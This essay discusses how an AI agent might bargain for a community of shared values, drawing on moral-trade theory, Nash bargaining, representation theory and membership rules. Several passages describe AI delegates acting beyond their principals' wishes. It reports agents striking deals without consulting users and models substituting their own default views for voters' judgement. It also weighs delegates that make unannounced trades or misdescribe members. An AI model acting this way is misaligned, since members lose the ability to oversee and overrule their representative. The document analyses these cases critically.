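# Representing a Community of Shared Values Through One AI Bargaining Agent

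## What does it mean for one AI to bargain for a community of values?

A value community is a group of people who share a moral or ideological aim closely enough to want to bargain for it together, though they differ on its details. Examples include people who want to protect wilderness and people who want to prevent suffering. Such communities already bargain through human agents. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, counts more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since then.

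An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates for others. A personal delegate acts for one person, and a group delegate acts for a community. A delegate's principal is the person or community it acts for, and its counterparty is the party on the other side. Its mandate is the set of instructions and limits under which it may negotiate and agree. Group delegates for communities of shared values are still mostly hypothetical, but the theory of the deals they would make is older than the idea of using them.

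### Trade between people who disagree about morality

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defined moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in meat production, and she gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to help people in poor countries. He eats meat because it is slightly more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the agreement at any time.

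Neither has persuaded the other. Paul still thinks animals don't count, but because he changed his diet, several hundred dollars more go to the poor each year, and he thinks that is well worth the small sacrifice. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. The deal works because each gives up something that matters little to them and a lot to the other.

Two parties who are directly opposed on one issue can still trade if they agree on another. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, one to a gun rights charity and the other to a gun control charity. These donations would roughly cancel out, so the colleagues instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

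The main practical obstacle is trust, which Ord divides into two kinds. Factual trust concerns whether Paul is keeping to his diet, and receipts, check-ups or money held in escrow can help with this. Counterfactual trust concerns whether Paul would have gone vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria is paying for nothing. This is much harder to check, since Paul himself may not know.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) extends the idea from friends to ideologies. In its example, deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most wild habitat. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If winning is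 worth 100 to a side and losing is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

Tomasik then describes a compromise in which the welfarists get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated wildlife that cannot suffer. He estimates that each side would get a value of about 60 for certain from this compromise, compared with an expected 50 from the fight.

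The extra value comes from diminishing returns, which let each side secure what it cares about most while taking fairly little from the other. Some agents have increasing returns instead. If an agent's valuation rises with the square of the matter it controls, half the universe is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it prefers a coin flip for everything to an even split. Tomasik suspects that such agents are rare.

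### What counts as a good bargain

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal, here 50 and 50. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off, such as moving from 50 and 50 to 60 and 60. A deal is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

Usually several deals pass this test, and the parties will disagree about which to pick. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If a deal is worth x to the ecologists and y to the welfarists, the solution maximises (x − 50) × (y − 50).

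Suppose the parties can choose either Tomasik's compromise or a lottery between it and total victory for one side. Ord suggests lotteries as a way to create options in between. The compromise alone gives each side a gain of 10, so the product is 100. A lottery with a 90% chance of the compromise and a 10% chance of ecologist victory is worth 64 to the ecologists and 54 to the welfarists. Their gains are 14 and 4, so the product falls to 56. The same lottery with welfarist victory instead also gives a product of 56. No other mixture beats 100, so the Nash solution is the compromise alone.

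If the ecologists instead have a 70% chance of winning the fight, the disagreement point moves to 70 and 30, and they will refuse a deal worth 60. With the same options, the Nash solution becomes a five-in-eight chance of the compromise and a three-in-eight chance of ecologist victory, worth 75 to the ecologists and 37.5 to the welfarists. The welfarists' payoff drops by more than a third because they are weaker, even though nobody's values have changed. Tomasik openly accepts that compromises follow power, regardless of people's intuitions about fairness.

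One advantage of the Nash solution for moral trade is that the parties never have to agree on how a unit of ecological value compares with a unit of relieved suffering. If the welfarists' values ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, every product would grow tenfold and the same deal would win.

### Why advanced AI could make these trades large

Moral trade is uncommon today. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that this could change once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the paper, doubt that people will converge on one correct morality, even with excellent AI advice. If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, they think trade between people who still disagree is the most likely way to reach one.

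Part of their case is that people with different moral views want different things. If most people would be content with a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way, a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, could have the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mostly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

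The rest of the case is that superintelligence would reduce the friction in bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to allow iron-clad contracts, make the cost of striking a deal tiny compared with the gains, and provide a vast number of delegates who have time to search for deals that people would have missed. They seem right about factual trust. It is less clear how an iron-clad contract helps with counterfactual trust, because it can force Paul to stay vegetarian without revealing what he would have done otherwise.

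Moorhouse and MacAskill also attach demanding conditions, the most serious of which concerns threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extract resources from someone who does care. In bargaining terms, the threat lowers the victim's disagreement point. On views that weigh bad outcomes heavily, carrying out even a few such threats could wipe out most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem in depth, and they are not sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

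Power must also stay fairly dispersed, because if nobody powerful holds a view, nobody has anything to trade on its behalf. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively argues for spreading power widely because doing so leaves more gains from trade. Majorities must not ban things that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority. The values must be compatible, too. Two people who both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Gains from trade also shrink when each side wants ever more resources for one very particular purpose.

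Timing also matters because some bargains are possible only while the outcome is unknown. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude it controls, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee it about 5,000. Once one side has clearly won, it has little reason to offer the split. A community that takes too long to settle its position could therefore lose the deal, but if it rushes, it gives up whatever its members would have learned by waiting.

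### What the delegate would do

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026) gives the most concrete description of the delegate's job. The delegate first builds a model of what its principal wants by reading background documents and asking the principal about the points where it is least sure. It then models the negotiation and chooses a strategy. It talks to the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator, a separate system that can receive private information from both sides without passing it on.

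If the delegate isn't confident about what its principal would think on an important question, it asks the principal. At the end it returns with a proposed deal and an analysis of the trade-offs, including why getting more would be difficult.

Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make a system reliably pursue its principal's deeper interests instead of pleasing the principal in the short term. It also notes that impossibility theorems imply a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, unless the designers give up many good deals.

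Simpler AI bargaining agents are already in use, and they differ most in when the principal gets a say. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had agents interview 69 of its employees and then buy and sell belongings for them. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals without checking with the employees before agreeing. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic said it did not think agents should be deployed this way.

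*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and joins group deliberations while the user is away. The user can check the agent's contributions afterwards and edit or withdraw them at any time. This works for an ongoing discussion, but it would be less useful if the agent had already signed an agreement giving up a forest.

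All of these agents act for individuals. Forethought's sketches mention in one line that "some delegates might represent groups or coalitions". Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built agents to speak for individual people in policy discussions and note that they could represent organisations, communities or viewpoints instead. Neither source explains how this would work.

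The difficulty arises at each step of the delegate's work. A delegate can get one answer from Victoria about what she wants, but a community will give it as many answers as there are members. When it needs further instructions, it must know whether to ask everyone, a committee or the founder. When it returns with a proposal, somebody's approval has to count as the community's. Each member could instead have a personal delegate, but those delegates would still have to agree on a joint position if the community wants to bargain as one.

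### One hundred members and one offer

Suppose a nature community has 100 members, who all want to protect wilderness and also care to some extent about suffering. A counterparty wants some of the land the community protects, and offers to prevent 3 units of suffering for every unit of wilderness the community gives up. If there is no deal, the land stays wild and the suffering happens.

Each member has an exchange rate, which here is how many units of suffering must be prevented for that member to give up one unit of wilderness. We assume that all members report their rates honestly and that each rate stays the same however much land is at stake.

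| Members | Suffering prevented that each needs per unit of wilderness | How the offer of 3 looks to them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2 units more than they need |
| 35 | 2 | 1 unit more than they need |
| 25 | 10 | 7 units short |

If the community were one person, this deal would be an easy moral trade and a Pareto improvement at a rate of 2, and an easy refusal at a rate of 10. But 75 members think the deal would make the world better and 25 think it would make the world much worse, so it is not a Pareto improvement when members are counted individually.

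The delegate also cannot give the 75 what they want while leaving the 25 out of the deal, because the wilderness lost and the suffering the counterparty prevents are the same for every member. The 25 are also likely to be hard to persuade. Pelc surveyed roughly 4,300 Americans about moral trades over party politics and abortion. Large majorities were open to a deal, but people with stronger views were significantly less willing.

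To answer the counterparty, the delegate needs an aggregation rule, which turns the members' preferences into a single preference for the group. Reasonable rules give different answers here, because the average of the hundred rates is above 3 and the median is below it. So the delegate could know exactly what every member wants, report it honestly, and still not know whether the community accepts.

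## What makes a representative faithful to the members?

A rule for combining members' answers is useful only once it's clear which answers to combine. The delegate could follow members' instructions. It could serve their interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they ask for it. It could act on their reflective values, the ones they would hold if they knew more and had longer to think. Or it could apply the official doctrine that the community's leaders have declared. When these agree, as they often do, it doesn't matter which one the delegate follows.

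### A canyon nobody had seen

A representative can follow the leadership's instructions and still fail to protect what the members value, as happened at the Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation, in the mid-1950s. The US Bureau of Reclamation planned dams on the Colorado River, including one in Glen Canyon, and two more in Dinosaur National Monument. EBSCO's *David Brower*, a short biography of the club's executive director, describes how Brower followed the board's directives and agreed to drop the club's opposition to the Colorado dams if the Bureau gave up the two in Dinosaur. The club had narrowed its focus to defending land in the national park system, which included Dinosaur but not Glen Canyon. According to EBSCO's *Brower Becomes Executive Director of the Sierra Club*, nobody in the leadership saw Glen Canyon until it was too late.

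When Brower did go to Glen Canyon, he decided it was no place for a reservoir. Glen Canyon Institute's *David Brower* recounts that he was still trying to stop the dam on the day its gates closed. His values don't seem to have changed much, but he had learned what he was giving up.

Suppose an AI delegate for a nature community faces a similar choice. The counterparty plans one dam in a valley inside a park and another in an unprotected canyon. It will cancel the valley dam if the community stops opposing the canyon dam. Members have told the delegate to oppose all dams. Most of them live in dry towns that the dams would supply with cheap water and power. The delegate has surveyed both sites and is confident that members who saw them would care more about the canyon.

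| What the delegate follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Members' instructions | Refuses and fights both dams, even if it expects to lose both |
| Members' interests, read as their own welfare | Lets both dams go ahead in return for cheap water and power |
| Members' values after reflection | Offers the reverse trade, giving up the valley to save the canyon |
| Leaders' doctrine | Accepts, because only the valley is in a park |

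It would be absurd for a wilderness group's delegate to settle for cheap water, because people don't join the group to lower their bills. For a value community, "interests" must mean something closer to the success of the cause. But a delegate that serves the cause directly may not be representing the members at all. Pitkin (1967) finds a version of this problem in the 18th-century politician Edmund Burke, who thought interests existed objectively, unattached to particular people. Her book, *The Concept of Representation*, is the usual starting point for modern work on the subject. A delegate that took Burke's view of wilderness could overrule all 100 members whenever it thought they were wrong.

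### Instructions or judgement

Political theorists have long argued about whether representatives should do what their constituents ask or what they think best. Pitkin called this the mandate-independence controversy. The usual names for the two roles are delegate and trustee, which is confusing here because an AI delegate could play either role.

Burke gave the classic defence of independence in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". His argument doesn't carry over well to bargaining. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* shows, Burke was describing a parliament that deliberates for one nation with one interest. He contrasted it with a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, and a bargaining delegate is that kind of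 ambassador.

Strict instructions also cause a problem, because the other side will make offers nobody foresaw. A delegate with no discretion would have to refuse each one or go back to the members.

Pitkin kept both demands by defining representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The representative doesn't need an instruction for every act, but the people represented must be capable of judging for themselves, and their wishes must be able to make a difference. Serious conflict between them and the representative can occur, but it must not persist, and they must not end up objecting to what the representative does in their name.

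Brower did what the board wanted, but his deal does badly on this test because the board didn't know what it was giving up. The Los Angeles Times' *The Original Green Activist Keeps Going* reports that he later warned against trades between a place one has seen and a place one hasn't. An AI delegate in his position would pass if it surveyed the canyon, told the members what it had found and asked whether they still wanted the deal. Trading away the valley without telling them would fail the test, even if the delegate correctly predicted that they would change their minds.

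There is also some reason to doubt that it would be right. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. When the models weighed these voters' long-term interests instead of predicting their votes, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, which was closer to the models' default view. A representative that mistakes its own defaults for the members' better judgement would do the most harm to a community with unusual values.

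A delegate can be a mix of the two. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, separates three questions that the old debate treats as one: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it relies on, and how far it responds to sanctions. An AI delegate could aim only at what the community values, use its own judgement about tactics, and rely on the members' judgement about what to give up. It could also be easy to replace, as Brower was when the board forced him out in 1969.

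### Representatives nobody elected

All this assumes that members already have wishes and interests for the delegate to find. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that Pitkin took this too much for granted. He treats representation as a claim. The person making the claim presents someone as standing for a particular picture of a constituency, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. The picture is always selective, because the person making the claim has to "read in" the constituency's interests more than "read off" them.

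Suppose the leaders of the nature community tell the counterparty that their AI speaks for people who would give up a unit of wilderness to prevent 2 units of suffering. That rate is the median among the hundred members, but it leaves out the 25 who would need to prevent 10 units. Saward warns that claims like this can silence the people they describe, though he adds that those people can always "read back" the claim by asking who the leaders are to tell them what they want.

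If representatives partly create their members' wishes, it is harder to fault them for ignoring those wishes. An AI that interviewed members, framed their options and wrote the summary might be able to produce the consent it needed. Fossen (2019) replies in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that the represented can exist before anyone represents them and still be shaped by being represented, so it makes sense to ask whether a representative is responsive to them. That seems right for the hundred members, whose rates differed before any delegate described them.

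People can also become representatives without seeking anyone's approval. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white Southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners. Nobody had elected him to make these concessions. In *Democracy within, justice without*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021) argues that his audiences made him a representative by treating him as one.

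An AI could become a spokesman in the same way, if companies and governments found it convenient to ask it what environmentalists want. This would give it influence but not the right to make concessions on their behalf, which Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, holds requires the group's authorisation. She also holds that an audience has a duty not to treat someone as speaking for a group unless it has concluded that the person has the relevant knowledge, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. So a counterparty would also be doing wrong if it dealt with an AI because the AI was easier to bargain with than the members were.

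An AI's authority to bargain for a community has to come from some act by the members, such as a vote or an agreement they sign on joining. Leaders can appoint the AI only if members have given them the power to do so. Predicting every member's answer doesn't authorise a system to act for them, just as knowing exactly what price a friend would take for their house doesn't entitle you to sell it. Authorisation could be less formal. Salkin, for example, treats Martin Luther King Jr. as having had the informal authorisation of Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, where the bus boycott took place. Informal support may be enough for speaking on a community's behalf, but it seems far from enough for signing away a forest, where members should at least know what kinds of concession they are allowing.

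An authorised representative can still treat the people they represent badly. Salkin lists four duties towards the represented: to consult them, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She developed these for representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups, who have few other ways to protect themselves. Wilderness enthusiasts aren't usually in that position, but if their delegate negotiates faster than they can follow, they can't easily check its power either, so the same duties look like a reasonable minimum.

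### A delegate tougher than its members

Bargaining theory gives a reason to doubt that a faithful delegate should want what its members want.

Suppose a community and its counterparty have 100 units to split, and both get nothing if talks fail. If the community's delegate values outcomes exactly as the members do, the Nash solution maximises x × (100 − x), where x is the community's share, and each side gets 50. Now suppose the members would still get nothing if talks failed, but they send a delegate built to treat failure as worth 40 units, so that it refuses any smaller share. The Nash solution then maximises (x − 40) × (100 − x), and the delegate gets its 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70.

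The delegate has to actually value failure this way. If the members only forbade it from accepting less than 40, the Nash solution would stay at 50, because an even split already satisfies that rule.

With a human agent, pay can produce the same effect. Under the formula in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (Kirstein, 2009), an agent who earns 10% of any deal, or 4 units if there is no deal, will bargain as though no deal were worth 40. The agent wins 70, keeps 7 and passes on 63. An AI delegate might work for almost nothing, which would leave the members with nearly all of the 70. In Kirstein's model, the commitment must be irrevocable and the contract visible to the other side. Members might also constrain a delegate by requiring a vote on any deal.

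The counterparty can do the same thing. If the community's delegate has a floor of f and the counterparty's has a floor of g, the community gets (100 + f − g) / 2, provided the floors add up to no more than 100. If both floors are 40, each side gets 50 again. But each side still gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its own floor, so both are tempted to keep raising it. If both floors reach 60, they add up to 120, so no deal is possible and both sides get nothing.

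A mild form of this temptation already exists with AI agents. Anthis and colleagues found that simulated people had more influence on a group's policy when they told their agents to be less cooperative.

Value communities often bargain over things both sides share, and the same trap exists there. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models two nations bargaining over a public good, such as lower carbon emissions. If the agents also control what their own side does when talks fail, each nation gains by sending someone who cares less about the public good than the nation does. When both nations do this, they produce less of the public good and can end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. If the agents must hand that decision back when talks fail, both nations do better than they would have without talks.

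There is a good case that the tougher delegate is still faithful to the members. It gets them 70 instead of 50, and they may have chosen it for that reason, just as people hire a stubborn lawyer and don't feel betrayed by the stubbornness.

On the other hand, the delegate will sometimes do what every member would hate. If the counterparty can give only 30 units, the members would gladly take them, but the delegate will refuse and get nothing. The members can't overrule it, because the commitment works only if it is irrevocable. So the delegate gains its extra 20 units by committing to ignore the members' wishes even when they might matter most, which Pitkin's test rules out. If it also presents its floor as the members' real view, it misdescribes them to the counterparty.

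The case for calling the agent faithful is much stronger if the members set the floor themselves and knew they could lose the deal because of it, since the floor then reflects their wishes at the time they set it. The case is weak if leaders or the AI's developer set the floor. Value communities also have a reason for caution that someone selling a house doesn't, since much of the harm from a failed deal may fall on animals or forests, which had no say in taking the risk.

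A delegate is faithful to a value community, then, to the extent that:

- Members have given it the power to make the kind of concession it is making, either directly or through leaders they authorised to do so.
- It pursues the values that brought the members together, even where these differ from their private welfare, the developer's views or the leaders' doctrine.
- It follows their instructions unless it can explain why it should depart from them, and they can overrule it before it does anything irreversible.
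- When it thinks they would change their minds on reflection, it gives them the facts and asks.
- Members, including those in the minority, would recognise the description of them that it gives to the other side.
- If it bargains harder than they would, or they can no longer overrule it, they chose this knowing that it could cost them a deal, and they still decide what the community does if talks fail.

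## Who belongs to the community, and how are overlapping members counted?

All of these conditions refer to members, and so far the nature community has had exactly 100 of them. Real value communities rarely have a membership list. Nobody keeps a register of people who want to prevent suffering, and the Sierra Club's paying members are only some of the Americans who care about wilderness. Somebody has to decide whose answers the delegate collects, and that choice can determine the outcome of a deal before negotiations begin.

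### Voting on who may vote

Before the community could vote on its own membership, somebody would have to decide who takes part in that vote. An earlier vote to decide that would raise the same question, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem. In 1983, Frederick Whelan concluded that democracy "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who makes up the group.

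Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, points out that a Unionist and an Irish nationalist can both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about whether a referendum on Northern Ireland should include voters from Northern Ireland, the United Kingdom or the whole island. But Arrhenius thinks Whelan gave up too early on settling such disputes, because it is already part of the democratic ideal that people should have influence over decisions that affect them. He imagines the US government holding a referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon over Nevada or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout to Mexicans. Americans vote for the border, and if only Americans count, there is nothing undemocratic about the decision.

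The political theorist Robert Goodin takes this all-affected principle furthest. Who a decision actually affects depends on which option wins, which depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin includes everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. Fung and Gray (2024) explain in *The All-Affected Principle* that this would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't be used for its original purpose, drawing boundaries.

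It also seems to give a say to the wrong people, such as a rejected suitor in whom someone else marries, or job candidates in a hiring decision. David Miller, in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), argues that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand only that decision-makers give those interests due consideration. Whelan objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that this makes it a poor everyday procedure, but that it could still be the right ideal for judging procedures.

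The rival all-bound principle, usually called the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey the decision. Miller defends it, with reservations, because people who must obey rules risk domination, and a vote offers some protection. The principle explains well what was wrong in apartheid South Africa, where only non-Black people could vote on laws that applied only to Black people.

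The principle looks narrower than Goodin's, but he points out that states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to foreigners anywhere in the world. Miller answers that a law most foreigners have never heard of doesn't shape their lives, so it doesn't subject them in the way that would entitle them to a vote. Laura Valentini has a more basic objection in *Who Should Decide?* (2024). She argues that authority doesn't always require participation, since a teacher can set an exam without her pupils' votes. Letting people participate also isn't always enough to create authority over them. If your neighbours hold a referendum on an expensive plan to beautify the street, sending you a ballot doesn't oblige you to pay for it.

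### A group with no territory

Taken literally, the all-affected principle would give a vote to everyone affected by a community's deals, including people who don't share its values. If a community formed to protect wilderness negotiated a deal over a forest, loggers, nearby towns and the counterparty could all vote as members, and the community would no longer be a group that wants to protect wilderness.

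The all-bound principle is circular here, because the deal binds the members and we don't yet know who they are. But it does suggest a sensible limit, that the delegate shouldn't bind anyone who hasn't joined. Miller helps to apply this limit by separating who decides from whom the decision covers and which issues are up for decision. He notes that a mismatch between these can be fixed by changing any of them. If the community promises that its members will stop opposing a dam, it needs only its members to make the deal. If it wants to promise that nobody will oppose the dam, it should promise less rather than try to enrol everybody.

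Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* that any group of people may run their affairs together for mutual benefit, as long as they don't harm outsiders. This principle suits a value community well. Its first members can be people the founder happens to know, provided that they claim to speak only for themselves and those who join them.

Valentini thinks no general principle can settle who should decide, because the answer depends on the practice's purpose. She rejects shared culture or nationality as a principled basis for giving people a say. But a value community exists to advance an aim its members share, so by her own reasoning that shared aim should weigh heavily in determining who gets a say. The loggers' interests still matter to how the members decide, even if loggers have no vote.

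### Ways to test membership

The simplest test is self-declaration, under which anyone who claims to belong does. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, give a mathematical defence of this test. They treat a membership rule as a way of combining everyone's opinions about who belongs, and prove that self-declaration is the only rule that meets five conditions, such as respecting unanimous opinions and treating people in identical positions alike.

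They add that the proof isn't an endorsement of the rule, since anyone who dislikes the rule can look for a condition to reject. One of the five conditions is that the group can't be empty while anyone claims to belong, and a wilderness community could easily reject it. If the only person claiming to love wilderness owned a logging company, it would be reasonable to conclude that the group was empty.

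Self-declaration also lets people join to change what the group wants. In 2004 outside organisations urged their supporters to join the Sierra Club and vote in its board election, where several candidates wanted the club to push for tighter immigration policies. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hostile Takeover or Rescue*, anyone who had paid $25 by the end of January could vote. The campaign failed because the existing members turned out to vote. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Sierra Club Voters Defeat Challengers' Board Bids* (2004) reports that 171,616 of the 757,000 members voted, more than double the previous record.

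Groups whose members rarely take part are easier to take over. Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) had 51,000 members with full voting rights, but only about 300 usually came to its annual meeting, The Independent reported in *Fox hunters plot to hijack RSPCA's annual meeting*. A pressure group linked to supporters of hunting had 4,000 members.

Fake accounts would make this cheaper still. Suppose the nature community's delegate asks for the median of its members' exchange rates, which is 2. The counterparty creates 21 accounts and enters a rate of 1 for each. Now 61 of the 121 members have a rate of 1, so the median falls to 1 and the community's price halves. At $25 each, the accounts would cost $525. Interviews might not catch them, because a language model can write a different life story for each account.

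Another possibility is to ask people about their values and admit those who give similar answers. But the choice of questions can then determine whether the community accepts a deal. If only people who need at least 5 units count as "real" wilderness lovers, 25 of the original 100 members remain, and they unanimously reject the counterparty's offer of 3. If people who need more than 5 are excluded as fanatics, the other 75 remain and unanimously accept it.

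So the test should cover the shared aim, not the trade-offs, but then it is easy to pass. One of the Sierra Club challengers, a former governor of Colorado, argued that restraining population growth would help the environment. He could have answered most questions about protecting nature sincerely. Membership could instead be scored from 0 to 1, as in *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (2019), so that a half-committed person gets half a vote. This removes the sharp cut-off, but whoever designs the scoring still has a lot of power.

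Membership could also depend on what people contribute. Goss (2017), in *Voting Rights and Australian Local Democracy*, finds a similar approach in five of Australia's six states, where local elections still give votes to property owners or corporations and allow some people more than one vote. Tasmania caps the number at two. Requiring contributions makes fake members more expensive and filters out people who don't care much. But it favours the rich over the committed, and a mining company that wants a piece of land may be able to outspend everyone who wants to save it. Capping votes per person wouldn't prevent this if the company can create fake members.

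### Letting members choose members

The remaining test is the consent of existing members. *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) describes a family of rules that range from self-declaration to majority vote. Your view of whether you belong stands if enough other people share it. If the required number is 10, counting you, nine others must agree with you. Lowering the number to 1 gives self-declaration, and raising it to about half the group gives majority rule.

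Their rule is odd for a voluntary group because you would also need nine supporters to stay out. The more general consent rules in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (2022) have separate thresholds for the two cases, so a community could require nine sponsors for joining and none for staying out.

Growing the group from an agreed core is riskier. Asa Kasher proposed starting with the people whom everyone accepts, adding anyone whom at least one of them accepts, and repeating this until nobody new qualifies. One person who rejects everybody leaves the core empty, while a careless core member can admit many people. Rules of this kind often end up with nobody or almost everybody in the group.

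Cho and Saporiti show that consent rules are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can get a result they prefer by lying about who belongs. The result assumes a fixed set of people, so it covers lies by real members but not the creation of fake accounts. If a community admits anyone with ten supporters, ten fake accounts that get in can vouch for a thousand more.

Real members can misuse consent too, by keeping out anyone who might disagree with them. When hunting supporters began joining the RSPCA to reverse its opposition to hunting with hounds, the society wanted to exclude for two years anyone in categories that suggested sympathy with the campaign. According to Law Gazette's *Charities*, the High Court ruled in 2001 that freedom of association let the society exclude people whose membership it honestly believed would damage it. But the judge rejected automatic exclusion because it would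 catch people to whom nobody could object, and said that suspected applicants should have a chance to explain why the society should admit them. The Independent reported that the society later expelled the campaign's organiser, the Olympic rider Richard Meade.

A value community could reasonably start by letting people declare themselves members, then add protections where needed. It should check that each applicant is one real person, ask whether they share the aim, and give anyone it suspects a chance to respond. For each deal, it should stop counting new members before the negotiation begins, since that is when the counterparty has most reason to recruit them.

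### Animals and other beneficiaries

Animals can't join a community that works to prevent their suffering, though they may have more at stake than any of its human members. In a chapter of Bowman's volume, Arrhenius suggests that future people could have "guardian angels" who vote in their interests. A community could appoint similar guardians for animals.

Animals vastly outnumber members, so if each animal had a vote, their guardians would control the community. Choosing the guardians would also settle much of what people disagree about. An ecologist voting for a wild deer would protect its habitat, while one of Tomasik's animal welfarists might vote to eliminate it.

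It seems better to treat animals as beneficiaries whose interests the mandate protects. The community could also appoint a non-voting representative to object on their behalf. This has a real drawback, because animals can't vote out members who stop caring about them. But counting animals as members wouldn't solve this, since people would still cast the votes.

### Counting people who belong to two communities

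People often hold more than one of the values that communities bargain over. Suppose that, of 300 people, 100 belong only to community A, 100 only to community B, and 100 to both. Each community then has 200 members.

| How the 100 people in both count | Weight of A | Weight of B | Their share of the votes in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully in each | 200 | 200 | One half |
| Half in each | 150 | 150 | One third |
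| Fully in A, not at all in B | 200 | 100 | One half |

Full counting produces a total weight of 400 from 300 people, because the 100 overlapping members count twice. If bargaining weight depends on numbers, a third community with 200 members and no overlap would face a combined weight of 400 when it should face 300. People would also have a reason to join more communities. If 100 people founded ten communities and all joined every one, they would count as 1,000 people without creating any fake accounts.

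Dual citizenship raises a similar problem. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in one election, and reject several possible excuses for this double voting. *One woman, two votes* (2013), a blog post by a dual citizen, proposes that people rank their citizenships and vote only in the country they rank first.

By contrast, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle* that the weight of your vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects you, whatever weight you have elsewhere. If they are right, being a member of B is no reason to give you less say in A.

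Whether people who belong to both communities should count fully in each depends on whether the communities are making separate decisions. When A chooses a new chair, B's business is irrelevant, so all 200 members of A can have a full vote. But if A and B take part in the same negotiation, full counting gives some people two votes on one outcome, so each person's weights across the two communities should add up to one.

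### Who chooses the split

Splitting a member's weight equally between communities is simple, but it misrepresents someone who cares about wilderness nine times as much as about suffering. The communities shouldn't set the split, since each would want its members' full weight and might press them to prove their loyalty. An AI delegate could estimate the split from interviews, but it could get it wrong, and it is strange to assign a person's priorities without asking them how they would divide their weight.

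The remaining option is to let members choose how to split their weight between communities. This leaves some room for strategy, because they could move their weight to whichever community has the closest vote. A community could limit this by fixing the weights before anyone knows what deals are on offer. Half in each would be a reasonable default for people who don't choose.

The choice matters most when A and B bargain with each other. Suppose A is the nature community, B is a community that wants to prevent suffering, and B asks A to give up some wilderness in return for help with suffering. The 100 people who belong only to A oppose the deal, and the 100 who belong to both support it. A is tied at 100 to 100 with full counting, but rejects the deal by 100 to 50 with an equal split.

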